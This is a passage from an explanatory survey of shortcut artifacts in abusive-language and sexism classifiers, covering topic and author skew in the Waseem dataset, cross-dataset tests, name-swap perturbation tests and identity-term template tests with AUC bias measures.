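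The word lists suggest why. In Founta, the ten words with the highest PMI for abuse are all swear words, insults or slurs. In Waseem they are "commentator", "comedian", "football", "announcer", "pedophile", "mankind", "sexist", "sport", "outlaw" and "driver". Many of the tweets question whether women can commentate on football, and in this dataset the vocabulary of football occurs almost only in abusive tweets. (Founta's list isn't necessarily free of artifacts. Two of its ten entries are forms of a word that many Black Americans use among themselves without hostility.)

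To measure the effect, Wiegand and colleagues ran the classifier trained on the Waseem dataset on 500 additional random tweets that mention football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but when the researchers read the tweets, they judged at most 5% to be abusive. The topic misled the classifier just as a name did in the invented example. Of the roughly 350 tweets it flagged, at most 25 were abusive, so its precision was at most 7% and its false positive rate at least 68%.

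They also measured how much of the score on Waseem itself depended on such words. From the 100 words with the highest PMI, they picked 25 that seemed unrelated to abuse and removed them before training and testing. Macro F1 fell from 0.805 to 0.747, although these words made up only about 0.2% of the vocabulary. When they instead removed the 17 search terms that Waseem and Hovy had used, the score fell to 0.763. Some of those terms had become predictive too: "WomenAgainstFeminism" was associated with abuse, and "gamergate" with its absence. Even 0.747 is probably too high, since the cut-off of 100 words was arbitrary and other artifacts remained in the data.

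The other datasets sampled by topic have similar problems. In Warner, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" are in abusive posts, while 14.3% of all posts are abusive. By the arithmetic above, that is a likelihood ratio of about 24, enough to raise a post's score from 5% to more than 50%.

In Kumar, common Arabic personal names such as "Azan" and "Nahid" correlate strongly with abuse, so name artifacts are not limited to one cooking show. These names are a worse case than Kat's in one respect, because many people share them and they suggest a particular background. A classifier that relies on them would put a whole group at a disadvantage.

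### Why "kat" is not on the list

"Kat" is missing from the ten Waseem words, even though Waseem and Hovy's own model gave the sequence "kat" the fifth-highest weight for sexism. Nobody has published an explanation, but the tweets suggest one.

PMI is highest for words that occur almost only in one class. Most complaints about Kat and her partner Andre are not labelled sexist, so only 12 of the 34 public tweets that name her (35%) have that label. Abusive tweets also make up 35% of the merged dataset, so if this small sample is representative, the PMI of "kat" for abuse is close to zero. A football word that occurs only in abusive tweets has a PMI of 1.5. For the sexist class alone, which is 20% of the data, the PMI of "kat" would be about 0.8, still far below the maximum of 2.3.

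"Kat" probably ranks high partly because a trained model weighs words jointly. Since all the tweets labelled sexist name her without Andre, a logistic regression can give her name a large positive weight and his a negative one, which a count of single words can't do. Frequency may matter too, since penalising large weights tends to limit them to words that improve the fit for many messages.

Wich, Eder and colleagues (2021) also ranked words by PMI in *Bias and comparison framework for abusive language datasets*, but only for the sexist class. The word "kat" came third, behind "sexist" and "women". Merging the classes probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Their list also contains "like", "call" and "think", which can hardly be exclusive to sexist tweets, so they may have considered only very frequent words.

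An audit that stops at the ten highest PMI values can miss a name that the trained model relies on. The $z$-test would probably have caught "Kat". Very roughly 150 sexist tweets mention the name, and if these are 35% of all tweets that mention it, the total is about 430. Against a base rate of 20%, that gives a score near 8. But against the merged abusive class the score would be about zero, so the result depends on keeping sexism separate from racism.

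### Two accounts wrote most of the sexist tweets

An artifact can also come from the people who wrote the messages. Waseem and Hovy reported that 613 users had sent the sexist tweets, but Wiegand and colleagues found that two accounts had written more than 70% of them, "Yes You're Sexist" with 1,320 tweets and "Male Tears #4648" with 948. A single account wrote 99% of the racist tweets.

A classifier can benefit from this without seeing the account name, by learning an author's favourite topics and phrases and predicting abuse whenever they appear. Wiegand and colleagues note that two other research groups improved their results by giving the classifier information about authors, and tested the idea only on this dataset.

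The same concentration may partly explain the football words. None of the 17 search terms concerns sport, so the searches do not explain why the topic is so common. Waseem and Hovy mention that they identified a few prolific users in their first searches. Judging by its name, the account "Yes You're Sexist" may have existed to repost other people's sexist remarks and mock them, and remarks about women in football commentary would be likely targets. If so, many of the dataset's "sexist" tweets are from an account that objected to sexism. That would also fit the high proportion of retweets among the hateful tweets.

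Random splitting hides the problem because it puts each prolific author's tweets in both the training and the test set. According to *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), two users wrote 65% of the hate speech in the dataset, and Arango and colleagues showed that two leading models had overfitted to these users' language.

*You Are What You Tweet* (2020) reports that Arango and colleagues addressed the skew by keeping at most 250 tweets per user in each class, adding hateful tweets from another dataset, and putting all of each user's tweets in either the training set or the test set. This left about 7,000 tweets. A cap limits how much any one person can shape the data, but it doesn't limit the influence of a topic that hundreds of people discuss in the same weeks, as viewers of the cooking show did.

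### Testing on a different dataset

Wiegand and colleagues recommend testing a classifier on a dataset other than the one it was trained on, since the word "football" is unlikely to signal abuse in both. They did this for every pair of their six datasets. The table gives macro F1 scores, and the last column shows the average over the five other datasets.

| Trained on | Same dataset | Best elsewhere | Worst elsewhere | Average elsewhere |
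|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 0.882 | 0.858 (Founta) | 0.603 (Waseem) | 0.697 |
| Founta | 0.873 | 0.847 (Kaggle) | 0.613 (Kumar) | 0.694 |
| Razavi | 0.833 | 0.733 (Founta) | 0.602 (Warner) | 0.656 |
| Warner | 0.718 | 0.618 (Waseem) | 0.493 (Razavi) | 0.549 |
| Waseem | 0.805 | 0.617 (Warner) | 0.530 (Razavi) | 0.584 |
| Kumar | 0.704 | 0.693 (Kaggle) | 0.557 (Warner) | 0.626 |

The classifier trained on Waseem loses the most, 0.22 on average, which supports the suspicion that artifacts had inflated its original score. Classifiers trained on the three datasets with boosted random sampling do reasonably well on one another's data, scoring 0.70 to 0.86. But the case against sampling by topic is weaker than these results suggest, because the classifier trained on Kumar loses only 0.08, the least of all, and those trained on Kaggle and Founta lose about as much as the one trained on Warner.

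A score can also fall for reasons other than artifacts. The datasets come from different platforms, and their builders defined abuse differently, so a classifier may apply the rules it learned correctly and still fail the test. Bazaid and Zubiaga measured the effect of the definition alone, which is rarely done. Keeping the model, comments and labels the same, they replaced a gender-neutral definition of sexism in the prompt with the one their annotators had used, which covers sexism against women. False positives fell by about 13%, while recall barely changed. Criticism of men accounted for 22 of 115 false positives with the neutral definition and 1 of 89 with the annotators' definition.

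The share of sexist messages also differs between test sets, which changes precision even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet* (2024) trains on Kirk and colleagues' and Samory and colleagues' data combined, then tests on three other sets, in which 73%, 48% and 10% of the messages are sexist. A classifier with a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 25% would have a precision of about 95% on the first and 44% on the last. Comparing results across such sets therefore requires false positive rates as well as precision or F1.

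Better models narrow the gap between datasets but don't close it. Wich and colleagues trained a separate BERT model on an equal-sized sample from each of five Twitter datasets, and the model trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets still did worse on the other datasets than most of the other models. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) used text representations from large language models and got higher scores with larger models. But its classifier tended to label harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people as hate and to miss hateful tweets about the American far right.

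### Is the sampling to blame, or the source?

The six datasets differ in source as well as sampling. Wikipedia discussion posts don't read like tweets, so either difference could explain the scores. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, separated the effects of source and sampling by applying both kinds of sampling to the same source.

They drew samples of 20,000 posts from each of two large collections, one from Wikipedia discussion pages and one from Civil Comments, a platform for comments on news sites. They drew some samples at random and others by searching for words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". For Civil Comments, they also tried searching for "Trump" alone. They trained and tested a classifier within each sample and averaged the results over three samples of each kind.

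| Source | Sampling | Abusive | F1 for the abusive class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | random | 9.5% | 0.66 |
| Wikipedia | many topics | 6.2% | 0.52 |
| Civil Comments | random | 8.1% | 0.34 |
| Civil Comments | many topics | 9.3% | 0.29 |
| Civil Comments | "Trump" | 13.6% | 0.39 |

The samples drawn on many topics scored lower than the random ones in both collections, while the "Trump" samples scored slightly higher. Changing the source made a bigger difference than either sampling choice, shifting the score for random samples by 0.32. Razo and Kübler concluded that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling, and their figures support this, though the loss of 0.14 on Wikipedia isn't small.

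Razo and Kübler also cast doubt on the earlier comparison's figures for explicit abuse. Wiegand and colleagues had counted a post as explicitly abusive if it contained a word from an automatically extended list of 2,989 terms. In Razo and Kübler's random Wikipedia samples, 77% of the harmless posts also contain such a word. When three native speakers checked the 551-word list from which the longer one was built, they kept only 151 words and removed entries like "aloof" and "gossip". With the vetted list, the figure for harmless posts drops to 15%. The shares of explicit abuse in the six datasets are therefore probably too high, which weakens the evidence for a link between explicit abuse and good scores.

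The finding about football still holds, however. A search for "Trump" returns both abusive and harmless posts, and since the name is in all of them, it can't separate the classes. In Waseem, by contrast, football was almost absent from the harmless tweets. Because Razo and Kübler tested each classifier on posts from its own sample, their experiment could not reveal false positives on messages from elsewhere. They leave tests with differently sampled data to future work.

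Someone building a dataset may find it more useful to distinguish searches that return both abusive and harmless messages from searches that return mostly one kind. Sampling by topic is risky when the harmless messages come from a different source, or when annotators label nearly everything on the topic as abusive.

### Newer sexism datasets

Focused sampling is still standard practice. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse. Of these, 73 were collected by searching for keywords, 26 from pages or forums likely to attract abuse, and 25 from particular users. Many combined several methods.

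The organizers of EXIST, a series of competitions on detecting sexism in English and Spanish, took precautions against most of the problems that Wiegand and colleagues described. *Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025) describes how they collected the dataset's 10,034 tweets. They started with more than 400 search phrases, including some seldom used in sexist contexts, and downloaded over 8 million tweets. They then kept 346 phrases and, for each, took about 20 tweets for training, 3 for development and 6 for testing. No author appears more than once. The training tweets are from September 2021 to February 2022, and the test tweets from August and September 2022.

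These rules would have prevented two accounts from writing most of the sexist class, and they keep any single hashtag from dominating. The time gap between the training and test tweets helps expose shortcuts based on names in particular. If a woman's name predicted sexism only because of a quarrel in the news that winter, a classifier that relied on it would do worse on tweets from the following August. The test is less able to expose shortcuts based on topics, because the same phrases were used to collect both the training and the test tweets, so relying on one of those phrases could still raise a classifier's score.

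Spreading the tweets so thinly also makes artifacts harder to detect by counting. Suppose half of all the tweets are sexist and a phrase occurs only in its own 20 training tweets. Even if all 20 were sexist, the phrase's $z$ would be 4.5, just below the threshold of about 5, but a model could still learn to associate the phrase with sexism.

EDOS, the dataset of Kirk and colleagues, may have a different side effect. They asked annotators to mark abuse aimed mainly at groups other than women, such as racism or antisemitism, which falls outside their definition of sexism. It made up 2,098 of the 15,146 non-sexist entries, or 14%. Including this abuse is useful because a classifier can't learn to label everything hateful as sexist. But it could also turn racial slurs and words for religious groups into evidence that a message is *not* sexist. The classifier would then be more likely to miss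 abuse of, say, Muslim women, which the definition explicitly includes. Counting such words in each class could begin to show whether this happens.

EXIST has another source of false positives that better sampling cannot remove. Its basic task counts a tweet as sexist if it is sexist or if it describes or criticises sexism. In one example from Plaza and colleagues, a woman describes dozing off on the subway and waking to find a stranger's hand on her leg. A moderation system trained on these labels would learn to flag her tweet along with the abuse. A second set of labels distinguishes direct sexism from reports and criticism of it, so a developer could move the reports and criticism to the harmless class before training.

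## Tests that swap one person's name for another

A swap test measures how much a trained classifier relies on a name by changing only the name in a sentence and recording how the score changes. Counting words can show that a name predicts a label in a dataset, but not how much the classifier relies on it. Swap tests require neither labels nor access to the training data, so outsiders can test any system that gives them scores.

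*Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) presents a general version of the test. In one example, a toxicity model gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90. The same sentence scored 0.80 with Katy Perry's name, 0.74 with Taylor Swift's and 0.69 with Rihanna's. A moderator using a threshold of 0.75 would remove the first two and leave the others up. A sentiment model ranked the four differently and rated the sentence about Rihanna the most negative, so a name that worsens one model's score may not worsen another's.

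### The procedure

Prabhakaran and colleagues used 1,000 real comments from each of four collections: Facebook comments on politicians' posts, Facebook comments on other public figures' posts, Reddit comments, and posts from the forums of Fitocracy, a fitness site. Each comment had at most 50 words and contained a third-person singular pronoun, such as "he" or "her". Female and male pronouns were equally represented.

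They replaced one pronoun in each comment with a name, scored the result, and repeated this for every name on their list. Starting from pronouns avoids a sampling bias, since searching for comments that already contained certain names would have favored the topics and communities in which those names are common. However, some altered comments may read oddly, for instance if a man's name is followed by "her".

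Prabhakaran and colleagues used the names of controversial people, whom they chose by how often Wikipedia users edit the pages about them. They wanted names likely to affect the model's output, so we can infer little about ordinary names from their results.

### The four measures

Let $f(x)$ be the score of a comment with its original pronoun and $f(x_n)$ its score with the name $n$.

- The mean shift of a name is the average of $f(x_n)-f(x)$ over all comments.
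- The deviation is the standard deviation of a comment's scores across all names, averaged over comments.
- The range is a comment's highest score minus its lowest across all names, averaged over comments.
- The label distance compares the set of comments that the classifier flags with the pronoun to the set it flags with a name, averaged over names.

Here are invented scores for three comments and three names:

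| Comment | Pronoun | Name A | Name B | Name C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I saw her yesterday" | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| "She should resign" | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| "She is an idiot" | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Name A raises the scores of the three comments by 0.06, 0.10 and 0.02, a mean shift of 0.06. The mean shifts for B and C are −0.02 and 0.02. The comments' score ranges are 0.08, 0.13 and 0.03, which average 0.08. Their standard deviations are about 0.033, 0.053 and 0.012, which average 0.033.

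A mean shift near zero doesn't prove that a name has no effect, because score increases on some comments can cancel decreases on others. The range can grow but not shrink as the tester adds names, so ranges from lists of different lengths aren't comparable.

Label distance is easy to misread. For each name, it is the share of comments flagged in only one of the two versions, out of all comments flagged in at least one:

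$$1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of comments the classifier flags when they contain the pronoun, and $B$ is the set it flags when they contain the name. Suppose it flags 100 of 1,000 comments with the pronoun and 110 with the name, including 95 that it flags in both versions. Together the sets contain 115 comments, so the label distance is $1-95/115\approx 0.17$, but only 20 of the 1,000 comments (2%) have changed label.

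### Results for controversial names

The average range for the toxicity model was between 0.10 and 0.12 in all four collections, and the deviation was between 0.022 and 0.025. Both were highest for comments on public figures' posts. The sentiment model had ranges of 0.36 to 0.42, but its scale, from −1 to 1, is twice as long. Adjusted for scale length, it was a little under twice as sensitive to names as the toxicity model.

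On the Reddit comments, the mean shifts of individual names ran from almost −0.02 to over 0.03. The names of politicians and actors tended to raise the toxicity score more than those of musicians and athletes. The highest and lowest mean shifts differ by about 0.05, half the average range within a comment, so a name's effect depends a good deal on the sentence around it.

The label distance was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues write that this "roughly suggests" that 10–40% of the comments labelled toxic could change label. That range is too high if it refers to comments that lose their toxic label. If the classifier labels equally many comments toxic with the pronoun and with the name, about 5% of them lose the label at a distance of 0.10, and 25% do at 0.40. In both cases, an equal number of other comments gain the label.

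The label distance also includes any effect of replacing a pronoun with a name, regardless of whose name it is. A comment may score differently because "she" has become a first name and surname. The range and deviation avoid this problem because they compare names only with each other.

### Why borderline comments matter most

In a logistic regression, a name adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of "toxic", but its effect on the score depends on the starting score. Adding 0.4 to the log-odds raises a score of 0.50 by about 0.10, a score of 0.10 by only 0.04, and a score of 0.95 by less than 0.02. A name therefore has little effect when the rest of the comment already puts the score near 0 or 1. Neural classifiers usually turn their final sum into a probability with a similar curve, although the amount a name adds can vary with its context.

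In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) found this pattern in Perspective. They wrote 33 sentences containing the word "person", with toxicity scores ranging from low to high. They then replaced "person" with terms that were unusually common in tweets Perspective had scored as toxic in seven countries, including India, Nigeria and Mexico. Words such as "muslim" and "feminist" raised the scores of mid-range sentences more than those of other sentences, while strong insults raised every sentence's score close to the maximum. Most of the terms were group words or slurs, and few were personal names, so this is only indirect evidence about names.

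Ghosh and colleagues object to averaging over sentences because it hides how much a name's effect varies between them. A name with a mean shift of 0.03 might raise every comment's toxicity score by 0.03, or raise one score in ten by 0.30 and leave the rest unchanged. The second kind of name would probably cause more wrongful removals, even though the mean shift is the same.

Prabhakaran and colleagues found a correlation of −0.48 between the size of the score change and the comment's original score, so the scores of less toxic comments tended to change more than those of highly toxic ones. A single correlation can't show whether the largest changes were in the middle of the scale or at the bottom.

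Only comments close to the threshold can change label. Although scores change less near the top of the scale, the label distance remained high at high thresholds, probably because the classifier flags few comments there and a few label changes affect a large share of them.

### When a name carries meaning

The test assumes that a score should not depend on who a comment is about. *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations* (2020) relies on the same assumption when it replaces names with a general tag before training. Prabhakaran and colleagues admit that the assumption can fail. They contrast "he is like Hitler" with "he is like Gandhi", which a classifier should score differently. They argue that trends over a whole collection of sentences still indicate bias, as long as the sentences are varied.

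The reply works for most comments, since few compare one person to another, but it is less convincing for a list of controversial people. "We need more people like him" is harmless when said of most politicians but alarming when said of a dictator. The published chart obscures the names, so readers can't check how many would change a comment's meaning.

A useful test is whether knowing who the named person is would change how someone labels the comment. It would not for "It's not just you, Kat", a tweet from the cooking-show data, so the name should not affect the score. It would for comparisons with Hitler or praise of a mass murderer. A name can also become an insult, as "Karen" has for women whom the speaker considers entitled, and a classifier that ignored the word would miss part of the abuse.

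Because first names indicate gender, a fair test of a sexism classifier would replace women's names with other women's names. It could include men's names as a separate comparison, but without sentences such as "Belongs in the kitchen", whose label depends on the gender of the person named.

*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) points out that swapping a group word can change the correct label. *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) discards swaps that make a sentence much less likely according to a language model. That filter might remove some bad name swaps too, but it could discard good ones just because a name is rare.

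### Ordinary names from different countries

Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, tested names common in particular countries. They used software to find people's names in 8,891 random English tweets and replaced each name with a random one of the same gender from a chosen country, 50 times per country. They then ran four widely used tweet classifiers, including one for hate speech and one for offensive language.

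Swapping in British names increased the number of tweets flagged as hate by 23.5% compared with the original tweets, American names by 22%, French names by 10.5%, and Moroccan names by 2%. The larger increases for British and American names are surprising, and the pattern may differ for other labels. For example, the emotion classifier detected anger 60% more often with Moroccan names.

These percentages are relative to a small number of tweets. The number flagged as hate rose by 23.5%, while the number not flagged fell by only 0.2%, which implies that the classifier had originally flagged about 1% of the tweets. British names therefore added roughly two flags per thousand tweets. Barriere and Cifuentes used no labels, so they couldn't tell how many of the added flags were false positives.

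Swapping in names from any of the 15 countries in the main results raised the number of tweets classified as hateful and made the predicted sentiment more negative. The researchers suspect this is partly because the altered tweets no longer resemble natural ones. In a check of 100 tweets, 12% of the names the software detected were not people's names. Differences between countries are therefore more informative than differences from the original tweets.

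(Although the abstract speaks of "country names", the swaps used people's names. The names of countries can have an effect of their own. In *Mitigating Language-Dependent Ethnic Bias in BERT* (2021), a BERT toxicity classifier had a much higher false positive rate on sentences with "Afghanistan", "Iraq" or "Iran".)

### Women's and men's names

Marcé and Poliak (2022), in *On Gender Biases in Offensive Language Classification Models*, found that swapping names had hardly any effect. They put each of 212 names and pronouns in front of 860 tweets, in the form "Vanessa tweeted" followed by the original text. The list contained 100 popular American girls' names, 100 boys' names, six gender-neutral names and six pronouns or similar words. They tested three classifiers: one that averages word vectors, a recurrent neural network, and BERT.

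All three classifiers flagged slightly more tweets with men's names than with women's, by 0.35 to 0.49 percentage points. BERT flagged 26.60% with men's names and 26.11% with women's. Adding a name lowered BERT's score by 0.007 on average. Only "Jesus" stood out as more offensive, at +0.012, perhaps because people also use it as an exclamation.

The result is weaker evidence for the two older classifiers than for BERT. The older classifiers' average score changes were identical for 158 of the 212 names and pronouns. In the published example, "Vanessa", "Matthew" and "Oakley" produce the same score to six decimal places. This suggests that these classifiers converted most of the names into the same input, in which case they could not have treated those names differently. BERT did distinguish between names, and its score differences were still small.

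Here are the three studies' figures side by side:

| Study | Names | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prabhakaran and colleagues | controversial people | replaces a pronoun | label distance of 0.10 to 0.40 |
| Barriere and Cifuentes | common names from different countries | replaces another name | from 4.9% fewer to 6.1% more tweets flagged as offensive |
| Marcé and Poliak | common American first names | author of the tweet | 0.35 to 0.49 points more flags with men's names |

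Some of the disagreement comes from the units. The figures from Barriere and Cifuentes imply that their offensive-language classifier flagged about 7.5% of the original tweets. Changing Moroccan names to American ones would then add about 0.8 percentage points, close to the half a point that Marcé and Poliak found for gender.

Both of these are net changes, in which a tweet that loses its flag cancels one that gains it. Label distance counts changes in both directions and excludes comments the classifier never flags. In the example with 1,000 comments, the net change was one percentage point and the label distance was 0.17.

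The position of the name probably matters too. Marcé and Poliak studied whether classifiers score text differently when its author is a man or a woman. But Kat's name came to predict sexism because people wrote about her, and a name may affect BERT's output differently when it belongs to the person tweeting than when it belongs to the person under attack. A list of popular baby names is also unlikely to include "Kat", so a classifier with a strong name artifact could pass this test easily.

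### Famous people and people who share their names

Models can learn to associate a name with a famous person before training on labelled messages. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, gave the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, the prompt "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald". The model assigned "Trump" a 34% probability of being the next word, although nothing in the sentence concerns politics. For "Hillary", the probability of "Clinton" was 47%. If a classifier inherits such associations, they can affect how it scores comments about anyone named Hillary.

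Labelled examples can create the same kind of association. In *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) tested a Polish sentiment model from their own laboratory on the names of 24 politicians. The names alone scored between 42.3 and 56.6 out of 100. Scores varied more when the names were in neutral sentences than in politically charged ones, which fits the idea that a name matters less when the other words are strong.

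They then removed the texts that mentioned these politicians and retrained the model. After controlling for gender, the gap between politicians of the ruling coalition and those of the opposition Civic Coalition shrank from 5.8 points to 1.6. Some bias remained, possibly because the data still mentioned people such as Lech Kaczyński, a former president and the twin brother of one of the 24 politicians.

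In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 news sentences and asked seven language models to judge the sentiment towards each politician. To separate the effect of a politician's reputation from that of other information in the name, they replaced the politicians with invented people of the same gender, age and country. The differences between political camps largely disappeared, but women's names still received slightly more positive ratings than men's. For sentiment at least, who the person is seems to matter much more than what the name suggests about gender or origin.

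Three recent studies do not test whether swapping names changes toxicity judgements. Elbouanani and colleagues mention hate speech detection as something still to test. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, found that ordinary first names had only small effects on most judgements, and tested toxicity by changing dialect instead of names. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tests hate speech labels, but swaps group words instead of names.

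A new test would also need control edits, which are changes unrelated to a person's identity. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) found that, in a search model, replacing numbers or inserting nonsense raised one proposed measure of name bias as much as swapping names did. A tester of a sexism classifier could compare "Kat" with other contestants' names and with an invented woman's name. If the invented name raised the scores as much as "Kat" did, the cause would be the edit, not anything the classifier had learned about Kat.

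## Tests that place identity terms in harmless sentences

A swap test can show that a classifier scores two words differently, but not which score is wrong. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of toxicity classifiers that rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as non-toxic. Here the first rating is wrong, because the sentence is harmless whichever group it names.

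Template tests use sentence frames whose label should not depend on the group named, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" or "I hate all ___". The tester fills each frame with each identity term from a list. Because the right label is known in advance, the tester can calculate each term's false positive and false negative rates without annotators.

### Wikipedia comments and the word "gay"

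*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes such a test, built at Jigsaw for a neural network trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions of the classifier had given unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man".

Word counts suggested why. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In a test sample from the same collection, 9.6% of comments were toxic. At that rate, the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic is

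$$\frac{0.03\times 0.096}{0.005}\approx 0.58.$$

The same calculation gives about 48% for "queer" and 38% for "homosexual". "Feminist" was no more common in toxic comments than elsewhere, so not every identity term was skewed in this dataset.

Dixon and colleagues picked about 50 identity terms by hand and generated 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. To sum up the results in one number, they defined the false positive equality difference, which adds up how far each term's false positive rate lies from the overall rate:

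$$\text{FPED}=\sum_{t}\left|\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_t\right|$$

Here is an invented example with three terms:

| Term | Harmless sentences | Flagged | FPR | Distance from overall FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gay" | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| "Canadian" | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| "elderly" | 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| All | 300 | 75 | 0.25 | sum: 0.70 |

A classifier that flagged all 300 sentences would get a perfect score of 0, because its error rate would be the same for every term. Testers should therefore report the error rates alongside this measure. Like the range in a swap test, the measure also tends to grow as testers add terms.

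Dixon and colleagues report a value of 74.13 for their original classifier, but the maximum for a single model with 50 equally frequent terms is 25. A model reaches that maximum when it flags every harmless sentence for half the terms and none for the other half. The team trained each model ten times, so the figure is presumably a sum over the ten runs. If so, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points on average.

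### Measures based on ranking

The equality difference depends on the threshold. Dixon and colleagues chose the threshold that made the false positive and false negative rates equal on ordinary comments. Many researchers prefer the AUC ("area under the curve"), which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1.0 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

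A single AUC can hide a problem with one group. In a simulated example from Dixon and colleagues, a classifier scores all comments containing "short" too high. It still ranks those comments well against each other, with an AUC of 0.93, the same as for "tall" and "average". The AUC drops to 0.79 when all the comments are pooled, because harmless comments about short people score higher than toxic comments about others.

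Their first remedy for this, the "pinned AUC", turned out to have a flaw of its own. According to *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), it can obscure bias unless the tester carefully controls the proportions of toxic and harmless messages. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, replaced it with three separate measures:

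- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless messages that both mention the group.
- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares harmless messages that mention the group with toxic messages that do not. A low value points to false positives.
- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares toxic messages that mention the group with harmless messages that do not. A low value points to missed abuse.

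They applied these measures to the first public version of Perspective's toxicity model, using the template sentences. The last column of the table shows how often a harmless sentence with the term scored higher than one with another term. This should happen about half the time. The column is calculated from another of their measures, the average equality gap.

| Term | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Outscores other harmless sentences |
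|---|---|---|---|---|
| "homosexual" | 0.98 | 0.43 | 1.0 | 100% |
| "gay" | 0.98 | 0.57 | 1.0 | 98% |
| "lesbian" | 0.99 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 97% |
| "bisexual" | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 85% |
| "female" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 49% |

The BPSN value of 0.43 means that a harmless sentence with "homosexual" received a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence about another group 57% of the time, even though the subgroup AUC looks excellent for every term.

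A classifier with a perfect BPSN AUC can still produce false positives at a particular threshold. Suppose harmless messages score 0.6 when they mention a certain group and 0.2 otherwise, while toxic messages score 0.8 or more. Every toxic message scores higher than every harmless one, so all three AUCs are 1.0. But a moderator with a threshold of 0.5 would still remove every harmless message about the group. A threshold of 0.7 would avoid this, but the moderator couldn't work that out from the AUCs.

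Harmless sentences containing "bisexual" usually scored higher than other harmless sentences, but the shift was mild, with a BPSN AUC of 0.97. The equality gap detects such shifts, but only the false positive rate at the threshold in use shows whether they push harmless messages over it.

### Words for women in sexism classifiers

Perspective's first model handled "female" well, but classifiers trained on sexist tweets did much worse with words for women. Park and colleagues filled frames such as "You are a (adjective) (identity term)" with kind and offensive words and with pairs like "man" and "woman", producing 576 pairs of sentences. They trained three types of neural network, each with three kinds of word representation, on two collections, one based on Waseem and Hovy's tweets without the racist class and the other the Founta dataset of general abuse.

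With two groups of equal size, the equality difference is simply the gap between their false positive rates, which makes these figures easy to read:

| Training data | AUC on tweets from the same dataset | AUC on templates | Gap in FPR between female and male words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist tweets | 0.85–0.91 | 0.54–0.66 | 14–37 points |
| General abuse (Founta) | 0.92–0.96 | 0.85–1.00 | 0–5 points |

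The bias was towards female words in every case. Park and colleagues attribute it to how often such words appear in sexist tweets and to a lack of harmless examples.

Among the classifiers trained on sexist tweets, the one with the smallest gap, 14 points, also had the lowest template AUC, 0.54. It was close to guessing on these sentences, so its small gap is little evidence of fairness.

The low template AUCs probably have another cause besides the shortcut. Park and colleagues count a sentence as abusive if it contains an offensive word, so "You are a stupid man" should be flagged. But a classifier trained to find sexism against women would be right not to flag it. The harmless sentences are a fair test of such a classifier, but the abusive ones partly test whether it detects abuse other than sexism against women.

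Sobhani, Sengupta and Delany (2023), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, found a similar contrast using the newer measures. They rewrote some of the training tweets in gender-neutral language and tested on three sets of 1,002 template sentences, one each with female, male and neutral words. After training on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, the BPSN AUC was 0.58 for female words, 0.79 for male words and 0.81 for neutral words. The subgroup AUCs differed much less, at 0.72, 0.75 and 0.75. After training on the Founta tweets, all the BPSN AUCs were at least 0.98.

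### Comparing words for women with one another

Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini (2019), in *Unintended Bias in Misogyny Detection*, designed a test for misogyny alone. They took synonyms of "woman" from a thesaurus, added plurals, and dropped any word that appeared fewer than three times in the training tweets. They put the remaining 12 terms into templates such as "appreciate ___" and "hit ___", which gave 1,464 sentences, half of them misogynous.

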